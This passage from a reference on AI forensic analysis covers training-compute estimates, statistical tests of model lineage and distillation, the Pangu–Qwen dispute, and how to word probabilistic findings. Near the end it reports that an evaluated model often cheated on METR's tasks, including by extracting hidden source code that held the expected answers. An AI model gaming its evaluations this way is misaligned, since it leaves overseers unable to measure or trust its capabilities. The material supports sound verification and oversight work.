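which is again 20% of the main run. If the text stays private, the Commission counts all of it, including the 13.5 trillion tokens that the developer threw away. If the developer publishes all the text, the Commission doesn't require it to count any of this compute. The chance of exceeding the threshold would be 57% in one case and 40% in the other, and the released weights could be identical.

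Better information about D would make the counting rule even more important. If the developer confirmed the figure of 25 trillion tokens to within 10%, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 3% without the extra 20% and about 91% with it.

A poor report of the finding might read:

"Training this model took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold."

The analysts have left out the later training and presented a guess about D as a measurement. An official would probably close the case, although the model is slightly more likely than not to be over the threshold.

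An overhedged version might read:

"It is not possible to determine whether the model exceeded the threshold, because the developer has not disclosed its training data and all estimates depend on assumptions."

All of this is true, but it would also be true of a model trained with a thousandth as much compute, so the official can't tell whether the case deserves attention.

A sound version might read:

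"There is about a 57% chance that training this model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counted under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025."

The analysts should then give their reasons:

"Our central estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. The released files show 60 billion active parameters, but we inferred the 25 trillion training tokens from the developer's earlier models. We also assumed that later training added 20%. Without that 20%, the chance would be about 40%. Our confidence is low, and a token count from the developer could change the estimate substantially."

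The sound version omits the word "likely" because 57% is barely inside the range for that term. If later training had added 15% instead of 20%, the chance would have been 53% and the correct term would have been "roughly even chance".

### What the weights leave out

Analyzing a model's released weights can't answer every question about compute. Suppose a developer abandons three training runs, each of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and starts from scratch each time until a fourth run of the same size succeeds. The released weights come only from the fourth run, though the engineers may have learned a lot from the other three. Under the Commission's rules, the total would probably be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a government that wants to know how much computing power the developer has would be more interested in the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used across all four runs.

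Analysts can also miss runs that did contribute. Prignano and colleagues trained three further versions of Limite from the same starting point and averaged their weights into a single file of the usual size. An analyst who assumed that one run had produced this file would leave out the other two.

A teacher model's compute is invisible for a different reason. In distillation, training the student on each token takes the same calculation as it would if a person had written the text, so the student's 6ND is the same whether the teacher took 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The weights or outputs may still hold clues to which teacher the developer used, but those clues concern lineage rather than compute. Limite learned from millions of worked solutions in this way, and its 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP includes neither the teachers' training nor Limite's own reinforcement learning, in which a model practises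 on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The figure therefore shows how little compute a developer may need once good teachers exist, but it greatly understates the compute it took to first reach that level of mathematical ability.

A model's weights don't show who paid for its training. The arithmetic is the same whether a company owns its chips, rents them or uses a government's supercomputer, so investigators need contracts, cloud records or company accounts to find out. The statement "Company A used 10²⁵ FLOP to train this model" also attributes the training to Company A. That attribution may be wrong even if the compute figure is right, for instance if Company A started from another developer's weights.

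## Stating which model another model came from

A company that publishes a model may have trained it from scratch or started from someone else's weights, and the documentation often doesn't say which. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that over 60% of models on the site list no parent model, and nobody verifies the parents that developers do list. Analysts can look for evidence of a model's lineage in its weights or in the text it produces.

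### Comparing two sets of weights

Before training starts, a developer fills the network with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of *hidden units*, small components that learn to respond to some feature of the text. Chance largely determines which unit learns which feature, so there is no reason to expect unit 57 of one model to resemble unit 57 of another that started from different random numbers. But if a developer copies a model and trains the copy further, its unit 57 will usually still resemble unit 57 of the original.

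*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds several statistical tests on this fact. In the simplest, an analyst measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model, say, 99 times, measuring the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is no better than a random one, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles. If it does, the *p-value* is 0.01. A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least this strong if the models are independent.

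Reaching very small p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also pair each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other and check whether the paired units are in the same positions. They calculate a p-value for each layer and combine the results.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 pairs of related models had extremely small p-values. One model, Llemma, had 750 billion more tokens of training than Llama 2, but the p-value for that pair was still too small for the software to store (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the same tests gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

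Two independent models might also look related because their developers trained them in similar ways. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design on the same text, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. Four tests at four stages of training gave p-values from 0.027 to 0.93. Sixteen independent tests would produce at least one value as low as 0.027 by chance about a third of the time, so that result isn't alarming. The models had seen only 18 billion tokens, though, so this check doesn't cover a full-length training run.

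An analyst can conclude from a low p-value that two models aren't independent, but not that one came from the other. For example, Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama aren't independent because both came from Llama 2, but neither came from the other. Analysts need release dates or other records to work out which model came from which.

Zhu and colleagues also have a version of the test that compares models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed roughly as true p-values would be. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Analysts can therefore report which parts of a model are related to another model, which is more informative than a single verdict on the whole model.

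### Looking for the training order in a model's outputs

Simply comparing what two models write is an unreliable way to tell whether one came from the other. In the same experiments, Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of Llama 2, its ancestor, than the predictions of two unrelated models did.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for something more specific. Language models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. A developer, Alice, can therefore check whether another developer's model, Bob's, remembers her training text in the order she used it:

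1. Alice takes a random sample of her training text and notes when each passage appeared.
2. She measures how probable Bob's model finds each passage.
3. She subtracts the score that an unrelated model gives the passage, since some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. She calculates the correlation between these scores and the training order.

If Alice shuffled her text at random, an independent model contains no information about the order, even if Bob trained it on the same text. Any correlation between the model and that order would be due to chance, and Alice can calculate how improbable it is.

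Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 12 models fine-tuned from OLMo and 29 from Pythia, two families with public training data. Every OLMo derivative had a p-value below 10⁻⁴, and all but three were below 10⁻¹³. All but four of the Pythia derivatives had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text. The original model's developer would have had trouble identifying these derivatives, but whoever fine-tuned them would have had a worse model.

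Few outsiders can run this test because it requires the training order, which most developers keep private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### What a p-value doesn't say

A p-value can be tiny even when the resemblance is weak. The correlations in the training-order test were only between 0.001 and 0.1. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is almost no evidence. With a million passages, the same correlation gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The correlation is equally weak in both cases, but with more passages Alice can be surer that it exists.

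A p-value of 0.01 also doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the models are independent. To estimate that chance, investigators have to combine the evidence with how probable the relationship was beforehand, as with the likelihood ratio. Among the 141 unrelated pairs in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, we would expect one or two to have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance.

Even an overwhelming result can leave a lot unanswered, as a finding by Kuditipudi and colleagues shows. Researchers often use a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, its developers trained it on a dataset from which they had removed duplicate documents. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the model retained information about the training order of the original dataset, duplicates included.

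Chance can't plausibly explain this, so the documentation is almost certainly wrong about the data. But the test provides no evidence about why it is wrong. Someone may have pointed the training program at the wrong dataset, or trained both versions correctly and then uploaded the wrong file. The 10⁻⁶⁰ result therefore wouldn't support a journalist's claim that the developers had misled their users, because that is a claim about intent.

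The p-value also leaves out the analysts' own mistakes. If there is a one in a thousand chance that they loaded the wrong file or made a coding error, that risk matters far more than the 10⁻⁶⁰. Having someone else repeat the test would help more than collecting more passages to reach 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused the company in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

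Yoon and colleagues looked at the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Each layer has four main sets of attention weights. They calculated how widely the numbers in each set vary (their standard deviation), giving four curves for each model that run from its first layer to its last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated how closely Pangu's followed Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927.

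This figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because unrelated models don't score about zero. In the group's comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. An ordinary significance test doesn't help, because it checks only whether a correlation differs from zero. For two 48-layer models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, although 0.5 is an unremarkable score for this method.

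The paper did contain a background for the 0.927, but it was too small to give a useful false-alarm rate. Twelve models form only 66 pairs. Even if none of the other 65 scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate for independent models could still be above 4%. The pairs also share models, so they provide less information than 65 separate comparisons would. A better background would have included independent models with similar designs and training, like the two that Zhu and colleagues trained for this purpose.

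The score was good grounds for further investigation. Pangu also resembled Qwen in its feed-forward layers, another part of the network, and Yoon and colleagues showed that known derivatives keep curves very similar to their parents'. But they went much further, writing of plagiarism and possible fabrication in Huawei's technical report. They also said that the model's core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but the standard deviations of a model's weights can't show what its engineers knew.

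The accusers also had evidence from outside the weights. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can reuse code without using the weights.

Huawei's research lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that the company acknowledged following open-source practices in some of its code and said it had licensed and marked the components properly. That is a reasonable answer on the copyright notice, but the parts of the statement that these outlets reported include no other explanation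 for the similar weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it.

The words "came from" had caused a similar argument in February 2024, when the New York Times reported that some of the technology in Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, came from Meta's Llama. EleutherAI, a research group, replied that the newspaper had misread an online discussion and that 01.AI had done nothing unusual. "Technology" can mean the design of the network, which many developers share, or the trained weights, which took most of the money to produce. A report on lineage should specify which it means.

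### How modelDNA words its results

Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about "a bare 0.927" for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. They built their tool, modelDNA, partly in response. It uses the same attention curves as HonestAGI and three other kinds of evidence.

The tool lets a user compare two models number by number without downloading either one in full. For each large set of weights, it picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, using a fixed rule so that the positions are the same in every model of that shape. The user then reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool combines the evidence into a score between 0 and 1, reports a match at 0.90 or above, and labels scores between 0.50 and 0.90 "suggestive, not conclusive".

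Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose parentage the developers had documented, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases and gave no false alarms. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They warn that users should trust the ranking more than the exact scores, because they set the scale using artificial examples.

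The tool reports every result with the scores of unrelated model pairs, and it always describes a match as "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X". It flags a contradiction only if the developer has explicitly claimed a different origin, so it doesn't flag a developer for leaving the parent field blank.

The fixed phrase keeps readers from inferring misconduct from similar weights. But on its own, "consistent with" is as vague as it was in the nuclear reports, so the background scores matter more than the phrase. A reader who learns that the suspect scored 0.97 and that none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66 has some idea of how unusual the match is.

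### Screening thousands of models

A test that works well on one suspect can produce mostly false alarms when analysts apply it to everything. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models, of which 5 derive from a particular restricted model. The test detects 90% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it will correctly flag

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 models

and wrongly flag

9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10 models.

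Only 4.5 of about 14.5 alarms, or 31%, are correct. A press release announcing 14 illicit copies would probably be wrong about 10 of them.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, as the table shows for the same 10,000 models.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 280 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 98% |

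modelDNA made no errors on the 107 unrelated pairs in its test. If those comparisons were independent, a false-alarm rate as high as 2.8%, the figure in the top row, would still have a 5% chance of producing that result. The real rate may be far lower, but this result is not enough to justify screening thousands of models and publishing the matches.

Analysts also need to know whether the false alarm rate applies to each model or to each comparison. The modelDNA database holds 37 base models. If a test wrongly flags 0.1% of comparisons, checking 10,000 models against all 37 produces about 370 false alarms, and only about 1% of all alarms are correct.

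The same positive result justifies much more confidence when investigators already have reason to suspect copying. Suppose that, before the test, they estimate a 20% chance of copying based on a leftover copyright notice and a tip from an employee. With a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a positive result raises that chance to more than 99%. A report should therefore explain why the analysts tested this model and how many others they tested.

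Statistics about groups of models need similar care. Cisco found that Qwen models made up 14.9% of one catalogue of 1,159 models but 21.7% of the closest matches to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The share was 28.1% for Nemotron models with documented Qwen weights, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those with Llama weights. This ordering would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00002). But the share for models built on NVIDIA's own weights was also above the 14.9% base rate, so finding Qwen among a particular model's closest matches is weak evidence of where that model came from. Cisco sensibly describes the result as "concordance with documented lineage" rather than a reconstruction of how NVIDIA trained the models.

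### Distillation and account records

Distillation doesn't copy weights, so Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a teacher and its student as independent, and modelDNA can't detect the connection either. Analysts have to look in the student's writing for patterns typical of the teacher's.

In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a method called SCOUT to identify which teacher model a student model came from. They ask the student and several possible teachers the same questions and replace each word of the answers with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They count sequences of three to five parts of speech and average the counts into a profile for each possible teacher, leaving out patterns that all the teachers use about equally often. Finally, they measure how close the student's answers are to each profile.

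A teacher with a very ordinary style would seem close to every student. Jang and colleagues correct for this by comparing the student's distance from each teacher with the other teachers' distances from that same teacher. If the closest teacher doesn't stand out from the next closest, SCOUT can withhold a verdict.

They tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two models DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. SCOUT traced all twelve to R1, whether the questions were about mathematics or general conversation. Most of the rival methods traced at least nine with mathematics questions, but none traced more than four with conversation. SCOUT also correctly didn't trace the two original base models to R1. The result is impressive, but the twelve shouldn't be counted as separate successes because they descend from two closely related models, and two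 negative cases are far too few to show how often SCOUT raises false alarms.

In this example, DeepSeek had distilled its own model and published the result, so R1's influence wasn't illicit. A developer's model might also pick up a teacher model's style from a public dataset. Finding that a model learned from R1's responses doesn't establish who collected those responses or whether the collector had permission.

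Developers who sell access to their models also have evidence in their own account records, which outside analysts normally can't see. Jang and colleagues note that these companies now prohibit customers from using responses to train competing models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that others had tried to collect responses for this purpose.

Account records and writing style support different claims. A company might use its records to show that 500 accounts asked a million similar questions in a week. Payment details or network addresses might link the accounts to a rival, although a reseller could make that link less certain. Neither finding would prove that the rival trained a model on the answers, since it might have used them only to test its own model or never used them at all. Investigators would need evidence of training from the rival's model, such as its writing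 style, or from the rival's internal documents. An accuser should state its confidence separately for the collection, the customer's identity and the training, because the evidence for one may be much stronger than for the others.

### Negative results and missing ancestors

A negative result means little if the test would probably have missed what analysts were looking for, just as the CTBTO's stations might miss a very small explosion. If analysts start with a 50% chance that one model was derived from another, a negative result from a test that detects 90% of derivatives and rarely gives false alarms lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test can't detect this type of derivative, the chance stays at 50%.

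SOLAR-10.7B's developers made it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Because modelDNA can't yet line up models with different numbers of layers, it returned "NO_MATCH" for SOLAR despite the documented parentage. It did report the layer mismatch, but someone who passed on only the verdict would have reported that SOLAR had no known parent. When the tool can't calculate a piece of evidence, it uses the average for unrelated models instead. This protects developers from false accusations, but it also makes some true derivatives look unrelated.

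Further training can also hide a relationship. One version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' test needs only text from the suspect model. They tried it on a Pythia model whose training order they knew for the first 100,000 steps. With 19 million tokens of text from the model at step 100,000, the typical p-value was 0.00026. After another 43,000 steps of training, the same amount of text gave 0.29, which an analyst could easily get from an unrelated model. A developer can also disguise a model's origin deliberately, and no existing test withstands every attempt.

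If the true ancestor is missing from the reference library, some methods will name the wrong model. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by comparing 80 of its responses with those of 115 known models and choosing the closest. It was right 81% of the time, but every model tested was in the library. Because the method always chooses one of the 115, it would misidentify any model outside the library. An official who sees "81% accurate" needs to know that the figure applies only when the correct model is in the library.

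A relative of the true ancestor can be even more misleading because the match is real. Bin Adil and Aamir also use modelDNA to work out the proportions in which a developer merged several models. When they gave the tool AlphaMonarch's true parent and two decoys, it assigned all the weight to the parent. When they left out the parent and supplied older ancestors, it assigned 44% to a grandparent. The tool did not classify this as a merge, but an analyst who reported only the percentage would have described a merge that the developer did not make.

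An analyst who finds no match could write:

"We compared this model with 37 base models and found no match. The comparison would miss a parent that is not among the 37 or that has a different number of layers, and it cannot detect distillation."

An official who reads this won't mistake it for a finding that the developer trained the model from scratch, and can see which models to add to the comparison.

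## Putting an AI forensic report together

A report on a suspect AI model can make claims about anything from the number of weights in a file to the conduct of a government, and a hurried reader may assume the claim about the government is as certain as the weight count. No published standard appears to separate such claims. The format below is this reference's own proposal, adapted from the nuclear and intelligence practices described earlier, with any other sources named in the text.

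*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for AI audits, proposed by Brundage and colleagues. The levels grade how thoroughly auditors investigate. At the top level, which Brundage and colleagues say isn't yet feasible, auditors inspect sites at short notice, take apart samples of hardware and look for active deception. An official also needs to know what the auditors concluded and how sure they are.

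### Five levels of claim

| Level | Who may state it | Typical wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | any analyst who publishes the method | "The file contains 40 billion weights." | a second group gets the same result from the same file |
| Characterization | the same analysts | "The model uses all its weights for every token." | measurements and agreed definitions |
| Finding on compute or lineage | a technical group with a reference library | "There is about a 75% chance that this training run exceeded the threshold." | error rates on known models, and tests of other explanations |
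| Attribution to a developer | investigators who can obtain records and question people | "It is likely (about 70%) that Company A trained this model." | the finding, plus contracts, accounts or testimony |
| Breach of an obligation | the body that the law or agreement names | "Country B failed to declare this training run." | the attribution, the text of the rule and the accused party's reply |

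The last row has a precedent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, a technical body would compile evidence, and an Executive Council of states would determine whether anyone broke the agreement. The United States and China would also receive all the technical body's information and assess it independently. They might well disagree, and a report with separate levels would let them see whether they disagreed about the measurements or only about who was responsible.

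### Six parts of each statement

The *claim* should describe one event precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether it happened. A claim about training compute has to include the threshold and the counting rule.

The *probability* goes in the same sentence as the finding, as both a word and a number, because readers often misjudge the word alone. *Confidence* goes in a separate sentence with the reason for it. That reason should cover the analysts' data and their independence, including who paid them and who could have changed the report's text.

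Under *alternatives considered*, analysts list the other explanations with a probability for each. If the figures don't add up to about 100%, the analysts have left something out. Under *what would change the judgment*, they should name a specific document or test, so that an official knows what to ask for.

*Dissent* means the view of any analyst who disagrees, with that analyst's own number and reason. Averaging the numbers would hide the disagreement. If four analysts say 80% and one says 30%, the average is 70%, which none of them believes.

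A measurement rarely needs all six parts. The result, the method and a checksum (a short code that identifies the exact file) are usually enough.

### An invented case

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Larkfield, a company in Country B, publishes an open-weight model called Heron. Larkfield says it made Heron by briefly training Tern, an older open-weight model. That training would have used far too little compute to require a declaration. A rival company claims that Larkfield trained Heron from scratch.

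Five analysts consider three explanations and agree on a starting probability for each. In the first week they run a quick comparison of Heron's weights with Tern's and find no match. They think this test catches 75% of derived models, since a developer can disguise a copy. Tern's 40 points therefore shrink to 10, and the probability that Larkfield's rival is right about training from scratch becomes

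40 / (40 + 10 + 20) ≈ 57%.

Over the next seven weeks, they compare Heron with 60 base models, Tern included, using tests that catch 95% of derived models. They believe the 60 include 80% of the other models Larkfield might have started from. Again they find no match. These results replace the quick test, because the same disguise might fool both. Tern's 40 points shrink to 2 and the other models' 20 points shrink to 4.8, so the probability rises to

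40 / (40 + 2 + 4.8) ≈ 85%.

| Explanation | Before testing | After one week | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trained Heron from scratch | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Heron derives from Tern | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| Heron derives from another model | 20% | 29% | 10% |

Training Heron from scratch wouldn't necessarily have crossed the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Heron has 40 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. From similar models, the analysts guess that it trained on 8 trillion tokens, and they are 90% sure this is within a factor of 2.5 of the true number. The usual formula gives about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an 88% chance of exceeding the threshold. If Heron derives from an existing model, they assume that the further training stayed below the threshold. The chance of an undeclared run above it is therefore 0.57 × 0.88, or about 50%, in the first version of the report and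 0.85 × 0.88, or about 75%, in the final one.

| Part | First version (one week) | Final version (two months) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and probability | There is a roughly even chance (about 50%) that Heron came from an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. | It is likely (about 75%) that Heron came from an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. |
| Confidence and its basis | Low. We have compared Heron only with Tern, using one quick test, and have guessed the amount of training text. | Moderate. Two laboratories compared Heron with 60 models and got the same results. The amount of training text is still a guess. We did not use the rival company's analysis. |
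| Alternatives considered | Heron derives from Tern (14%) or another model (29%), or someone trained it from scratch below the threshold (7%). | Heron derives from Tern (4%) or another model (10%), or someone trained it from scratch below the threshold (10%). |
| What would change the judgment | The comparison with 60 models, due in seven weeks, could move the figure a long way in either direction. | Larkfield's training logs, or a match with a model missing from our library. |
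| Dissent | None. | One of five analysts says about 50%. She thinks an unpublished parent model is more probable than the others do, and that our library would miss half of such models. |

The final version still doesn't say who trained Heron. Investigators then find that Larkfield rented 1,000 chips for 60 days shortly before the release. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed, the chips could have supplied about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This shows that Larkfield had enough compute, although it might have used the chips for something else. The investigators decide that if the undeclared run took place, there is a 90% chance that Larkfield carried it out. The probability of the attribution is then

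0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 68%.

An attribution can never be more probable than the finding it depends on. If the investigators think the contract also makes the training run more probable, they can raise both figures, but they should say they have done so. At the fifth level, they can write only that the agreement's council has not yet considered whether Country B broke its obligations.

The summary for a minister might read:

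"It is likely (about 68%) that Larkfield, a company in Country B, trained the AI model Heron in a large undeclared run. The main doubt is whether Heron was built from a model we have never seen, which Larkfield's training records could settle. The council has not yet decided whether anyone broke the agreement."

The summary uses 68% instead of 75% because the minister will be thinking about Larkfield. If it gave only the higher figure, someone would soon apply that figure to the company.

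### How AI evaluators word their judgments now

OpenAI made four public statements in under a month about whether its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

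The series began on 7 August with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in which the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By itself, this phrase could mean a probability of 5% or of 95%. But OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, so it could apparently rule out Critical for a less capable model. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. From this context, an official could infer that OpenAI took the possibility seriously, but could not tell whether it thought the model had probably reached the Critical level.

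Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) made this harder. It quoted the phrase correctly but then called it "a designation". The word may have referred only to the category's name, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had already placed Astra in that category.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. This was a little clearer, because it told readers that some evidence pointed towards Critical.

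Then, on 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI listed its reasons. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

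This is good evidence of a dangerous capability. It less clearly covers the "many" systems in the definition, since the examples involve one JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have tested others, but a reader can't tell. OpenAI gave neither a probability nor a confidence level. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dropped the word "believe" and stated that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

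An unqualified statement is appropriate for a decision. OpenAI wrote the framework and can place a model in whichever category it chooses, just as the IAEA's Board can rule that a state has broken its obligations. But OpenAI also states what Astra can do, which is a finding and could be wrong. Two sentences would be more useful to an official, one announcing the category and one giving the probability that the model meets the definition. OpenAI also developed the model, tested it and judged the results. Its conclusion is more believable because it delayed the company's own product, although a reputation for building powerful models can also attract customers.

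METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it counted the cheating.

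| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The first interval would mislead anyone who saw it alone. It covers the uncertainty that remains after METR has decided to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't cover whether that decision was right. In the earlier threshold example, the rule for counting later training likewise changed the answer without any new data.

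METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. An official who read only about the failed measurement would have missed this conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance numbers "barely usable", which is fair, but they were not METR's main conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared them to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. An observer would distrust that scale but could still see that the person did not weigh 3,000 pounds.

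METR's summary for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave a time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, a range of 75 to 350 minutes and a judgment of low risk. That format is convenient when the measurement supports the judgment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have been clearer to put the judgment first and write: "We do not think this model can fully automate AI research. Our time-horizon test failed, so we rely on the trend and on scores that OpenAI gave us." METR should also have given a probability.

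METR did well to describe the limits on its independence, which few officials would have thought to ask about. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

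The organizational side of nuclear verification has been fairly easy to borrow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, bases its goals for verifying AI agreements on an IAEA framework. The scientific side is harder to borrow, for at least four reasons.

Unlike nuclear laboratories, AI analysts have few certified references to test their methods on, and they often have to trust a developer's account of where a model came from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a test that compares models' outputs to detect whether one was derived from another. The test needs control models that analysts know to be unrelated, and if the records for those controls are wrong, the error rate will be wrong too.

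The samples are also small. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared Llama 2's weights with those of three documented derivatives and reported scores of 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture all scored below 0.00005. The gap is large, but seven models are too few to estimate how often the test raises false alarms.

Developers could create better references as they train models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes software that records a signed fingerprint of the weights at each training step and reruns a random selection of steps to check them. On a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Models with such records could serve as certified references. However, 2 billion weights is small by current standards, and the method depends on developers agreeing to use it.

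The second gap is that AI has no equivalent of radioactive decay. Caesium-137 turns into barium at a rate nobody can alter, but a model's weights don't change with age. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a broader point. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a fair objection to a report that predicts harm, but it doesn't apply to counting weights, which any competent analyst can repeat.

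Tests that rely on a model's outputs are more fragile. Hu and colleagues lowered a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1.0 to 0.8. The fingerprint moved by an average of 0.975 on their scale, slightly more than the 0.943 that separated different models in the same family. An analyst who doesn't know the settings could therefore mistake one model for another.

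Weights can also be copied perfectly. When someone steals uranium, the owner has less of it and an inventory may reveal the loss, but a stolen model is still on its owner's server. Two identical files show that someone copied the weights, but not who copied them or in which direction. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several developers in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. These problems mostly weaken attribution. Perfect copies help at the earlier levels, because every laboratory can examine the same sample without using it up. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA so that anyone can recalculate its verdicts, and they point out that the Pangu dispute had no neutral party able to do this.

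Finally, the analysts may compete with the suspect. An AI company has the skill and data to investigate a rival, but it also gains if the rival loses customers. It could mislead people without falsifying anything. If it runs 20 independent tests on an innocent rival, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will implicate the rival, and the company could publish only that result. Companies should therefore disclose every test they ran and let an independent group repeat them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with governments. It suggests that inspection bodies would probably need to be international, because national inspectors might be too lenient at home and foreign ones might overreach.

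Each of these problems is a reason for analysts to state lower confidence, and sometimes a less extreme probability, but not a good reason to say nothing. If careful analysts stay silent, officials will still hear from the accuser and the accused. Each problem affects only some claims, so analysts should lower their confidence only in those. For example, a competitor's involvement doesn't weaken a count of weights that three other laboratories have repeated, but it matters a lot if the competitor chose which tests to publish.

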